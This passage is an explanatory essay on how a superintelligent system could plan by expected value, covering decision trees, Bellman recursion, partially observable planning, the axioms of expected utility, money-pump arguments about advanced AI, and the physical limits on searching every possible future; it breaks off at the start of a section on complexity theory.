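# How a superintelligence could plan by expected value across many possible futures

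## What an expected-value planner computes

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An expected-value planner is any system that lists its options, predicts the possible outcomes of each, rates those outcomes, and chooses the option with the highest average rating, weighted by probability. Operations researchers have studied models of this kind since the 1950s. The method is the same however intelligent the planner is, though a superintelligence would presumably have much better estimates to put into it.

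Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much they require. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry on AI alignment, requires only performance that is either well above every human's or optimal in every cognitive domain. He allows for merely optimal performance because a superintelligence cannot beat a careful human at games like tic-tac-toe. The whole tree of possible games is small enough to solve, and more intelligence doesn't help a player who has solved it.

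Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to be something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which makes a superintelligence an outstanding planner more or less by definition. He adds that it could still fall short of full instrumental rationality in some domains. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom's later book shifts between this meaning and two others: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and a single scale of general mental effectiveness. These meanings are worth distinguishing, but the broader ones also include planning. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties and put planning under executive functions, the abilities behind goal-directed behaviour. They expect a system with a serious weakness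 in any of the ten to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. Their scheme covers what a system accomplishes, not how it does so, and therefore allows for a superintelligence that gets the results of good planning without ever computing an expected utility.

The calculation itself starts from utility, a number that says how good an outcome is by the planner's standard. Utilities need not be sums of money, and their scale is arbitrary: doubling every utility, or adding ten to all of them, changes no choice. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

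$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $a$ is the option, $o$ runs over the outcomes that might follow, $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of $o$ if the planner takes $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. The reason for using the average rather than, say, the worst case comes from the axioms of consistent preference that underlie the theory. What follows takes the average as given.

### A tree with two stages

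The formula is enough for one choice followed by one roll of the dice. Most plans contain later choices as well, and for those the usual picture is a decision tree, a diagram of alternating choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. (Machine learning uses the same phrase for something else, a compact rule for a single decision.)

Suppose the planner owns land that may hold oil. It can take the safe option and lease the land out immediately, which has a utility of 50. Or it can take the risky option and drill a test well, which is equally likely to show good rock or bad rock. After the test, it can either continue to full production or stop and sell. On good rock, continuing has a utility of 120 and stopping 40. On bad rock, continuing has a utility of −60 and stopping 20.

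The planner solves such a tree by backward induction, working from its ends to its start and keeping the best choice at each decision point. It would continue at the good node, making that node worth 120, and stop at the bad node, making that one worth 20. Replacing the nodes with these values gives drilling an expected value of ½ × 120 + ½ × 20 = 70. Leasing is worth 50, so the planner drills.

Now take a planner that has to commit to its whole course of action in advance. It can drill and continue whatever the rock, or drill and stop whatever the rock, and either way it expects only 30. It should lease. The full set of possibilities is small enough to write out:

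| What the planner does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Lease | 50 |
| Drill, then continue regardless | ½ × 120 + ½ × (−60) = 30 |
| Drill, then stop regardless | ½ × 40 + ½ × 20 = 30 |
| Drill, then continue on good rock and stop on bad | ½ × 120 + ½ × 20 = 70 |
| Drill, then stop on good rock and continue on bad | ½ × 40 + ½ × (−60) = −10 |

Every row is a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation that may arise. The first three rows are also fixed plans, lists of actions the planner could follow without observing anything along the way. Leasing is the best fixed plan, by 50 to 30, but drilling is better, by 70 to 50, if the planner can react to the rock. The land, probabilities and utilities are the same in both comparisons, so the right decision today changes only because of a choice the planner will make later.

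The reason is the order of averaging and choosing. A committed planner averages over the possible states of the rock first and then picks the action with the better average, which gives max(30, 30) = 30. A planner with a policy picks the better action at each node first and then averages, which gives (120 + 20)/2 = 70. Picking first never gives a lower value, because a policy can always ignore what the planner sees. On similar grounds, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a plan as a mapping from situations to actions instead of a sequence of actions, because a sequence "may only rarely execute as expected" when actions have uncertain effects.

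Backward induction also spares the planner the job of listing policies. If the test well could lead to ten different nodes, each with its own choice between continuing and stopping, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to drill and then react, but only ten comparisons to make. (The nodes themselves still multiply with every further step.)

### The recursion in symbols

Trees become clumsy when many paths lead to the same situation, or when the process has no natural end. The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, which Kaelbling and colleagues define by four components:

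- $S$ is the set of states. A state is a description of the situation that contains everything the planner needs to predict what follows from each action. The oil problem has four: start, good rock, bad rock and finished.
- $A$ is the set of actions: lease, drill, continue, stop. Only two of them are open in any one state here.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. So $T(\text{start},\text{drill},\text{good})=0.5$.
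- $R(s,a)$ is the reward the planner can expect at once for taking action $a$ in state $s$. So $R(\text{good},\text{continue})=120$, while $R(\text{start},\text{drill})=0$, because drilling pays nothing until the planner has made its later choice.

A state must include every detail of the past that would help predict the next state and the reward for a given action. If a badly drilled well made later production more dangerous, "good rock" would no longer be a state, and the planner would have to split it into "good rock, sound well" and "good rock, damaged well". The model also values a whole history as the sum of the rewards along the way, whereas a tree can assign any number to the end of a path. If it matters that a promise from step two still holds at step nine, the state has to include a record of the promise.

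Backward induction then becomes a single line, known as the Bellman recursion after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V_t(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V_{t-1}(s')\Big],\qquad V_0(s)=0$$

$V_t(s)$ is the most the planner can expect to collect from state $s$ with $t$ steps left. The sum over $s'$ averages over chance events, and $\max_a$ picks the best action. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 for now. With one step left, $V_1(\text{good})=\max(120,40)=120$ and $V_1(\text{bad})=\max(-60,20)=20$. With two steps left, $V_2(\text{start})=\max(50,\;0+0.5\times120+0.5\times20)=70$. These are the numbers from the tree, in the same order.

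The planner's choice depends on its horizon, the number of steps ahead that it considers. With a horizon of one at the start, it compares 50 for leasing with 0 for drilling, because drilling could earn money only at the second step. It therefore leases, even though its model of the land is as accurate as before, because its horizon is too short.

Kaelbling and colleagues remark that a designer rarely knows the right horizon exactly. A common substitute is discounting, in which the planner looks ahead without limit but multiplies a reward $n$ steps away by $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight; at $\gamma=0.9$ it keeps less than 0.003%. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the formula as describing a planner that weights all rewards equally but faces a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the process ends after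 each step. In the oil problem, drilling is worth $70\gamma$ from the start, so the planner goes back to leasing once $\gamma$ falls below 5/7, about 0.71. A $\gamma$ that low could reflect impatience or a 30% chance that somebody confiscates the land between the test well and the next decision.

With a finite horizon, the best action in a given state usually depends on how much time is left, but with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, one fixed mapping from states to actions is optimal. The planner can find it by repeating the recursion until the values settle. If no state's value changes by more than $\varepsilon$ in the last round, acting on those values falls short of the optimal expected value by at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ from any state. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ that bound is 1.98, nearly two hundred times the last change, so a planner with a discount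 factor close to 1 needs more rounds to reach the same guarantee.

Genewein and colleagues point out that the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique solution in tasks without a fixed end, so somebody has to choose the discount, which sets how much distant rewards count. Like the utilities, the discount is part of the standard the planner uses to evaluate plans.

### When the planner cannot see its state

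So far the planner has known exactly what state it is in. In the oil problem, drilling is better than leasing only because of this knowledge. If the planner couldn't see the rock, its expected utility after drilling the test well would be at most 30, so it should lease for 50. Seeing the rock clearly raises its highest expected utility from 50 to 70, so it should be willing to give up as much as 20 units of utility to do so.

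Real instruments fall in between. Suppose the rock sample gives the right verdict nine times in ten. After a good reading, the planner assigns probability 0.9 to good rock, so continuing is worth 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × (−60) = 102, against 38 for stopping. After a bad reading, it assigns probability 0.1 to good rock, and stopping is worth 22, against −42 for continuing. The two readings are equally likely, so drilling is worth the average of 102 and 22, which is 62. In general, if the instrument is right with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least one half, drilling is worth $80q-10$. This is better than leasing only if the instrument is right more than three times in four.

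The model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process. It keeps the four components above and adds a set of possible observations together with the probability of each observation in each state. The planner cannot read off the state, so it tracks a belief state, a probability for every state it might be in. After it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, it revises its old belief $b$ into a new one $b'$:

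$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to $s'$, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of the observation if the true state is now $s'$, gives more weight to states that fit what the planner saw. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, except that the robot stays put if it tries to move past the end of the row. It starts out equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. From square 2 it would probably have reached the goal, so it now assigns probability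 0.10 to square 1, 0.45 to square 2 and 0.45 to square 4. It moves east again and still does not see the goal, which raises the probability of square 4 to 0.74. Although it has seen only squares that look alike, the robot now has fairly good evidence that it should turn round.

The planner needs the full set of probabilities. If it remembered only the most probable state and acted as if that were certain, planning would be simpler, but it could not tell a firm belief from a near tie and would have no reason to stop and ask for directions. A belief state contains everything about the past that would improve the prediction, so the Bellman recursion runs over beliefs just as it ran over states. Actions that gather information need no special treatment. A test well changes the land and also gives the planner information, and the recursion values both effects in the same units. The drawback is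 that there are far more beliefs than states, since even two states allow a continuum of beliefs. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller call a full belief state intractable to compute or even to represent in large problems, and cite work in which an approximate one stays fairly close to it in many settings.

A planner that is also unsure how the world works can use the same method. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent, starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as observations come in, and plans for the highest expected reward across the whole mixture. Genewein and colleagues explain that it is optimal on average over those environments under that weighting. AIXI must still be given a horizon or a discount, and its calculation is incomputable, so no computer can run it. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how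 closely current AI agents approximate this method, whether through explicit search added around a language model or through planning the model learned implicitly in training.

### Tables and simulators

For each action, a table of the function $T$ needs an entry for every pair of states, so even a small problem with a million states needs a trillion entries per action. Planners more often have a simulator. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) defines a simulator, called a generative model, as a procedure that takes a state and an action and returns the reward and one next state, drawn at random with the probabilities given by $T$. For example, a flight simulator with random gusts of wind can generate an afternoon's weather, but it doesn't list the probability of that weather.

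A simulator therefore gives the planner less information than a table does, but more than plain experience, because the planner can return to the same state and try again, which it cannot do with a real oil well. The planner has to estimate the probabilities by counting outcomes. If it simulates the test well 100 times, it will see good rock in about 50 runs, and its estimate for drilling will be near 70 with a standard error of 5. That is precise enough to compare with the 50 it would get from leasing. If it simulates the well only four times, there is a 5 in 16 chance that it sees good rock no more than once, values drilling at 45 or less, and leases. So a planner with a perfect simulator can still choose wrongly if it runs too few simulations, an error that a planner with the full table would not make.

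The table or simulator is the planner's world model, which it uses to predict what follows from an action. A programmer may have written the model, or the system may have learned it from data.

### What the planner takes as given

Kaelbling and colleagues state the planning problem for a planner that already has the rewards and a "complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. Outside a textbook, no one gives the planner these inputs, and the oil problem shows how each can fail.

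A planner's list of futures can be incomplete. Suppose the test well has a 5% chance of a blowout with a utility of −500, and that good and bad rock share the other 95% equally. Drilling is then worth 0.95 × 70 − 0.05 × 500 = 41.5, and the planner should lease instead. A planner whose tree has no branch for blowouts still values drilling at 70, and more careful arithmetic won't change that figure. A planner also cannot choose an action it never considered, such as leasing half the land.

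The probabilities can be wrong even when the list is complete. If good rock has probability $p$, drilling is worth $100p+20$, so leasing is better whenever $p$ is below 0.3. A planner that assumes $p$ is 0.5 values drilling at 70 and drills, which is the right decision whenever the true $p$ is above 0.3, even if the estimate of 70 is wrong.

Utilities also have a break-even point, which is 80 for production on good rock. If the planner rates that outcome at 120 but it deserves less than 80, drilling is a mistake. A planner that works on behalf of people gets its utilities from a preference model, which estimates how good people would judge each outcome to be. This estimate can differ from the true utility, which is how good the outcome is by the standard the planner was meant to serve. Better planning does not correct the difference. Bostrom argues that intelligent search for the best plan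 can serve any goal, so a better planner with the wrong utilities is better at reaching the wrong outcome. Errors in the utilities are also harder to notice than errors of prediction. The planner can check its forecast of the rock against what the drill brings up, but that doesn't show how much the neighbours minded the noise.

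## Why expected utility suits decision trees, and whether a superintelligence would use it

The planner in the oil problem ranks its options by their average utility. It could use another rule, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst case. The usual defence of the average is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the four axioms it needs:

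- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the planner either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If the planner prefers A to B and B to C, it will accept some small enough risk of C to get A instead of B, and refuse some large enough one.
- **Independence.** If the planner prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance $p$ of A (and otherwise C) to the same chance of B (and otherwise C), for any C and any $p$ above zero.

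According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $U$ such that the planner always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

The proof shows where the utilities come from. In the oil problem, the best outcome has a utility of 120 and the worst −60. By continuity, the planner finds some gamble between these two outcomes exactly as good as leasing. With these utilities, the gamble's probability of the best outcome is 110/180, or about 61%, and that probability can serve as the utility of leasing on a scale from 0 to 1. Independence then lets the planner replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Every lottery reduces to a single probability of the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected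 utility on this scale.

### A choice that comes after a chance event

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised a gamble that shows how independence relates to decision trees. The player has a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. In their 1979 study, 80% of respondents preferred the certain 3,000 when offered that choice on its own. Measured from the start of the gamble, however, the options are a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. When the question was put that way, 65% of respondents preferred the 20% chance of 4,000.

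Backward induction fails a planner with both preferences. Working back from the later choice, the planner keeps the 3,000 and discards the gamble, which leaves it with a 25% chance of 3,000. At the start, the planner ranks this below the plan it discarded.

An expected-utility planner can't get into this position. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the planner compares $U(3000)$ with $0.8\,U(4000)$ on arrival, and $0.25\,U(3000)$ with $0.25\times0.8\,U(4000)$ beforehand. Multiplying both sides by 0.25 doesn't change which is larger, so the planner prefers the same option at both times. It can still be cautious about money. If its utility is the square root of the winnings, it prefers the 3,000 on arrival, with an expected utility of 54.8 against 50.6, and also beforehand.

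The same holds in larger trees. The expected utility of a plan is a sum over the points the planner might reach, each weighted by its probability, so a better choice at one point improves the total whatever the other branches contain. The Bellman recursion can therefore replace an entire subtree with one number. This structure also makes the planner dynamically consistent, meaning that when it reaches a choice, it still prefers the action it planned.

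Whether people really change their minds midway is a separate question. When Kahneman and Tversky described the gamble in two stages and asked people to commit before the first stage, 78% chose the 3,000, apparently because they ignored that stage. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested the principles of dynamic choice with real money and found violations of "timing independence", roughly the principle that choosing before or after the chance event makes no difference.

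### Hammond's argument from consistent choice

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond used the link between trees and independence to argue for expected utility. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) presents a plain-language summary of his argument that was written by an AI model and that Hammond called very good. Hammond considers a rule that names at least one acceptable option at every choice point of every finite decision tree. He requires that only consequences matter, so if two trees make the same consequences achievable, the rule must lead to the same ones in both. He also requires the rule to be consistent, meaning that it must treat the rest of a tree as it would treat that part on its own, however the planner got there.

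Suppose the planner chooses A over B when it faces only those two. Now suppose it reaches that choice with probability $p$ and otherwise gets C. By consistency, it still chooses A if it reaches the choice. In a second tree, the planner chooses at the start between a chance $p$ of A and a chance $p$ of B, with C otherwise. The prospects are the same as before and only consequences matter, so it must choose the chance of A here too, which is what the independence axiom requires. The two requirements also yield completeness and transitivity, and adding continuity gives expected utility. Hammond later derived the same axioms, and a related principle for uncertain events, from a condition he calls prerationality.

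Hammond's proof makes the strong assumption that the rule covers every possible tree. Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, assume much less. In their example, an ice-cream vendor's profit depends on the weather (warm or cold) and the crowd (big or small). An analyst can draw the weather first, the crowd first, or all four combinations at once. If backward induction works with the weather first, the vendor must be able to evaluate the warm outcomes without looking at the cold ones. If it also works with the crowd first, the vendor must be able to evaluate the big-crowd outcomes without looking at the small-crowd ones. A theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman then implies that the vendor can evaluate every event separately, which is independence.

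Sarin and Wakker don't need known probabilities for this, but they do assume completeness, transitivity and continuity. Their conditions don't quite imply expected utility, because an outcome's value may still depend on the event that produces it. They consider this gap small. The order in which an analyst draws two chance events is arbitrary, so a planner that gives up the condition that this order doesn't matter may choose differently when someone redraws the diagram.

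### Planners that reject independence

The best-developed alternative for a cautious planner is risk-weighted expected utility. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends it with the example of Rhoda, who starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. With outcomes ordered from worst to best, the value is

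$$REU=u_1+\sum_{j=2}^{n} r(P_j)\,(u_j-u_{j-1})$$

where $P_j$ is the probability of getting outcome $j$ or better. If $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. Rhoda has $r(p)=p^2$, so a fair coin toss for 100 or nothing is worth only 25 to her.

With this $r$, and utility equal to money, Rhoda prefers the 3,000 in Kahneman and Tversky's gamble both beforehand and on arrival. She does reverse if the 75% branch pays 5,000 instead of nothing:

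| Planner and time of choice | Take 3,000 | Take the 80% chance of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, beforehand | 4,500 | 4,550 |
| Expected utility, on arrival | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Rhoda, beforehand | 4,125 | 4,172.5 |
| Rhoda, on arrival | 3,000 | 2,560 |

Before the agent reaches the choice, the gamble adds only a 5% chance of getting nothing to a prospect that is mostly good. Once the agent reaches the choice, that chance is 20%, and the 5,000 is no longer possible.

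Philosophers distinguish several ways for Rhoda to handle this. A naive Rhoda plans to gamble and then takes the 3,000. A sophisticated Rhoda predicts that she will take the 3,000, treats that as a fact about the tree, and would pay up to 47.5 in advance to have the option removed. An expected-utility planner never pays to lose an option, because it can always ignore one. A resolute Rhoda, of the kind the philosopher Edward McClennen defended, adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out. She gambles when she reaches the choice, even though she would take the 3,000 if the tree began with that choice.

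Buchak holds that both sophisticated and resolute choice make Rhoda's behaviour over time rational. The philosopher Rachael Briggs disagrees about sophisticated choice, and also argues that Rhoda loses a valuable tool for simplifying decisions, because part of a plan has no stable value of its own. Buchak accepts that this is a practical disadvantage but maintains that Rhoda can still simplify her problems in natural ways.

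The ice-cream stall shows how much this can matter. Suppose warm weather and a big crowd are independent and each has a probability of one half. The profit is 100 if it is warm and the crowd is big, 0 if it is warm and the crowd is small, and 50 if it is cold. The expected utility is 50 whether the tree starts with the weather or the crowd. But if Rhoda works backwards through the tree, she values the stall at 31.25 with the weather first and 25 with the crowd first. If she were offered a safe 28 to stay at home, she would therefore open the stall in the first case and stay at home in the second.

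The economist Mark Machina objects to the idea that a planner should forget the risks it has already run. In Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After one child wins, the other argues that the mother should toss again, since she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat away. She sensibly refuses because that child has already had a chance. Risks that didn't materialise can therefore still matter to a later choice.

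Sarin and Wakker point out that Machina and McClennen keep planners dynamically consistent by letting the value of one branch depend on what the other branches held. This gives up Hammond's consistency requirement, so the planner can no longer use ordinary backward induction. In the earlier oil example with ten nodes after the test well, the planner could not settle each node with one comparison and would generally have to compare all 1,024 ways to react.

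A defender of expected utility can answer Machina by describing outcomes more finely. If missing out after a fair toss is a different outcome from being passed over, the mother maximises expected utility after all. Hammond's framework requires something like this, because it counts anything that ought to affect the choice as part of the consequences. The risk is that fine enough descriptions would make any behaviour count as maximising expected utility. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has found a more disciplined way to redescribe Rhoda's preferences, but Buchak shows that it produces strange utilities. In one of her examples, Rhoda's worst outcome gets a redescribed utility of 5.1 and her best gets 2.4. Subtracting 3 from all the original utilities changes none of Rhoda's preferences, but the worst outcome then gets 0 and the best gets 1.2, which reverses their order.

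Pettigrew also argues that Rhoda's valuations are less accurate. An expected-utility planner values a bet that pays 100 on heads, a bet that pays 100 on tails, and a safe 50 at 50 each, while Rhoda values them at 25, 25 and 50. However the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected-utility planner and 6,250 for Rhoda. Buchak replies that this argument concerns the estimates as a set, and doesn't show that Rhoda would ever choose an act that is worse however the coin lands.

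### Would exploitation force an advanced AI into line?

None of this shows that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility. In a well-known argument that it would, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a planner that violates the axioms will accept a series of trades, known as a money pump, that guarantees it a loss, and that a sufficiently capable system wouldn't let this happen. Yudkowsky developed the argument further.

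A trader can exploit Rhoda, but only if she is naive. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays 5,000 with probability 75% and 3,000 otherwise. For a fee of 20, the trader offers to replace the 3,000 with an 80% chance of 4,000, and she accepts because beforehand the change is worth 47.5 to her. If the 5,000 doesn't come up, the trader offers to restore the 3,000 for another 20, and she accepts again. She ends up with what her original ticket would have paid, minus 20 if the 5,000 comes up and minus 40 if it doesn't. If she were sophisticated, she would foresee the second trade and refuse the first, and if she were resolute, she would refuse the second.

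Bales examines the argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence (systems at least roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks). He divides it into three claims and rejects each as stated: that violating any of the axioms makes a system exploitable, that advanced AI will avoid being exploitable, and that knowing such an AI maximises expected utility would help people predict what it does.

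Bales challenges the claim about the axioms by pointing out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. A planner that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and still pay a penny when the risk is 0.01% or smaller. This doesn't guarantee a loss, though it may look foolish. Bales suggests that continuity could instead be a simplifying assumption of the model. That seems reasonable, and it makes this the least damaging of his objections.

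The claim that advanced AI will avoid exploitation is harder to repair. Developers will put a lot of work into making systems competent, but Bales doubts that this work would remove every violation of the axioms. Company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three projects X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Z, X, Y, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Bales treats this evidence as only suggestive. His main argument is that an exploitable preference does harm only if somebody knows about it and is able and willing to exploit it. Such a person could also lie to the system, which works equally well on an expected-utility maximiser. Satisfying the axioms also takes computation and development effort that might have gone into other things, such as a better understanding of financial markets.

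Few humans could run a money pump on a superintelligence, so it would have less reason to remove its inconsistencies, though another superintelligence might be able to exploit them. But it would presumably also find them easier to detect and remove. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation probably moves advanced AI closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations it often meets, but not necessarily very close.

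Any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a system pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. It may be the victim of a money pump, or it may value a banana most at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. So the formula can't be used to predict behaviour without an assumption about what the system wants, and Bales thinks that assumption may be more informative than the formula.

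### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges the argument's assumption of completeness. Suppose a planner working for a town prefers a clinic with a garden to a plain clinic, but has no preference between either of them and a library. This lack of preference isn't indifference, because a planner who valued the library and the plain clinic equally would prefer the clinic with a garden to the library. Philosophers dispute whether options can really be incommensurable, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, they widely agree that people often treat them that way.

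Such a planner might trade the clinic with a garden for the library, and then the library for the plain clinic, since it has no preference against either trade. It would end up with a worse option than it started with. Thornley answers that the planner can avoid this by never accepting an option that ranks below one it has already turned down. This rule blocks the second trade without filling the gaps in the planner's preferences.

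Under this rule, however, a planner's options depend on its history. It could accept the plain clinic if it began with the library, but not if it had given up the garden. So Thornley's planner, like a resolute Rhoda, escapes by violating Hammond's consistency requirement. Bales suspects that an exploitation argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model behaviour, whereas Thornley asks whether an AI would actually decide by maximising expected utility. Bales leaves the dispute open.

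Hammond's theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it rules out preferences with gaps only for planners that already accept its consistency requirement. In the discussion accompanying the summary, Grilo accepts that a planner that finds two options equally good and one that can't compare them may both treat either option as acceptable. That is true for a single pair, but a test like the garden would tell the two planners apart.

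### Having the goal and doing the calculation

The theorems describe a planner's choices, and Bales distinguishes a system that calculates expected utilities from one that only acts as if it did. In the oil problem, a machine with the fixed instructions "drill, continue on good rock, stop on bad" makes every choice an expected-utility maximiser would make, but it contains no probabilities or utilities. A system could acquire such instructions through training, and its behaviour alone would not reveal whether it calculates expected utilities.

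The planner that ran too few simulations of the test well also aimed to maximise expected utility, but it could still choose wrongly even though it calculated averages. A superintelligence could fall short of that goal wherever its estimates are rough. It could also have preferences that violate the axioms, as Thornley's planner does, and still use expected-utility calculations for narrower jobs such as scheduling repairs, where the outcomes are easy to compare and it helps to solve each branch of the tree separately.

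## What it would cost to examine every future

A planner could avoid rough estimates by working through the whole tree. This is easy for the oil well, because the tree has only five endings. Suppose instead that the planner has ten actions at every step and that each action can turn out in ten ways. If a path is one complete sequence of actions and outcomes, each step multiplies the number of paths by 100. With one step per day, there are 10²⁰ paths after ten days and 10¹²⁰ after two months.

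A computer that examined a billion paths a second would take about 3,000 years to finish the ten-step tree, and one a billion times faster would take under two minutes. The extra speed hardly matters for a sixty-step tree, which would still take the faster machine 10¹⁰² seconds, far longer than the universe's age of about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

### The physical limit

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that all the matter in the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. He starts from the Margolus–Levitin theorem in quantum mechanics. It implies that a system with average energy $E$ above its lowest possible energy can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because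 each processor slows down in proportion. Lloyd applies this limit to the energy of all the matter within the distance light could have travelled, and multiplies by the age of the universe:

$$\text{operations}\approx\frac{\rho c^5t^4}{\hbar}\approx\left(\frac{t}{t_P}\right)^2\approx10^{120}$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the universe, $c$ the speed of light, $t$ the age of the universe and $t_P$ the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. The estimate ignores factors of ten or so. *The Observer World* (2026) puts the limit at about 10¹²¹, although the product of the inputs it gives is closer to 10¹²⁰. This difference hardly matters here because ten times as many operations would add only half a step to the planner's horizon.

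So a planner that spent one operation on each path, which is far too little to rate an outcome, would need all the operations the universe could have performed in its history for one sixty-step problem. Lloyd also estimated, deliberately on the high side, that all man-made computers had performed roughly 2 × 10³¹ operations up to about 2001. At one operation per path, that is enough for 15 steps, and using the entire universe instead would add only 45 more.

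By Lloyd's formula, a universe ten times as old could have performed 100 times as many operations, only enough to plan one more step ahead. Quantum search algorithms can find an item among $N$ in about $\sqrt N$ operations, but even a speed-up that large would only double the horizon to 120 steps. With only two actions per step and two outcomes per action, the tree still reaches 10¹²⁰ paths after about 200 steps.

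Memory is less of an obstacle, because the planner can explore one path at a time and keep only running totals for the steps along it. It could not store every path at once, since Lloyd estimates that the universe's matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, far fewer than the number of paths.

### Policies multiply faster than paths

The planner is looking for the best policy, and there are many more policies than paths. With $A$ actions, $O$ outcomes per action and a horizon of $H$ steps, the numbers are

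$$\text{paths}=(AO)^H,\qquad \text{policies}=A^{\,1+O+O^2+\dots+O^{H-1}}=A^{(O^H-1)/(O-1)}$$

The exponent in the second formula is the number of situations in which a policy has to name an action. There is one at the start, one for each of the $O$ outcomes of the first action, one for each of the $O^2$ sequences of two outcomes, and so on. With ten actions and ten outcomes, this gives:

| Steps | Paths | Policies |
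|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 10¹¹¹ |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 10¹¹¹¹ |

A planner that compared policies one by one would exceed Lloyd's limit at the fourth step. Over four steps, backward induction needs to rate only 10⁸ endings, which an ordinary computer can do, but the amount of computation still grows a hundredfold with every step.

### Merging paths, and the curse of dimensionality

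Many different sequences of events lead to the same state. If an oil company tests its northern plot and then its southern one, it usually ends up in the same position as if it had tested them in the opposite order. If the two positions are the same state, everything that can follow is the same too, so the planner needs to work it out only once.

The Bellman recursion takes advantage of this by storing one value for each combination of state and number of remaining steps. Suppose there are 1,000 states, again with ten actions and ten outcomes each. One round of the recursion adds up 100,000 terms, so sixty rounds take six million. The same problem drawn as a tree has 10¹²⁰ paths. The amount of computation in the recursion depends on the number of states and grows only in proportion to the horizon.

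But the number of states also grows exponentially. If the company has 100 plots, and each is untested, good or bad, there are 3¹⁰⁰ states, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and every further plot triples the number. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. Continuous quantities cause the same problem. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so a planner that distinguishes 100 levels of each has 10²⁸ states to value.

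*The Observer World* estimates that the universe has performed 10¹²¹ operations, and calculates that 402 bits are enough to number each of them. A situation described by 402 independent yes-or-no facts therefore has about as many possible states as there have been operations. A town council's budget probably involves more than 402 such facts. Most of them don't matter to any one decision, but the planner has to know which ones it can leave out.

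### Complexity results and their conditions

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Computer scientists usually treat such problems as tractable.

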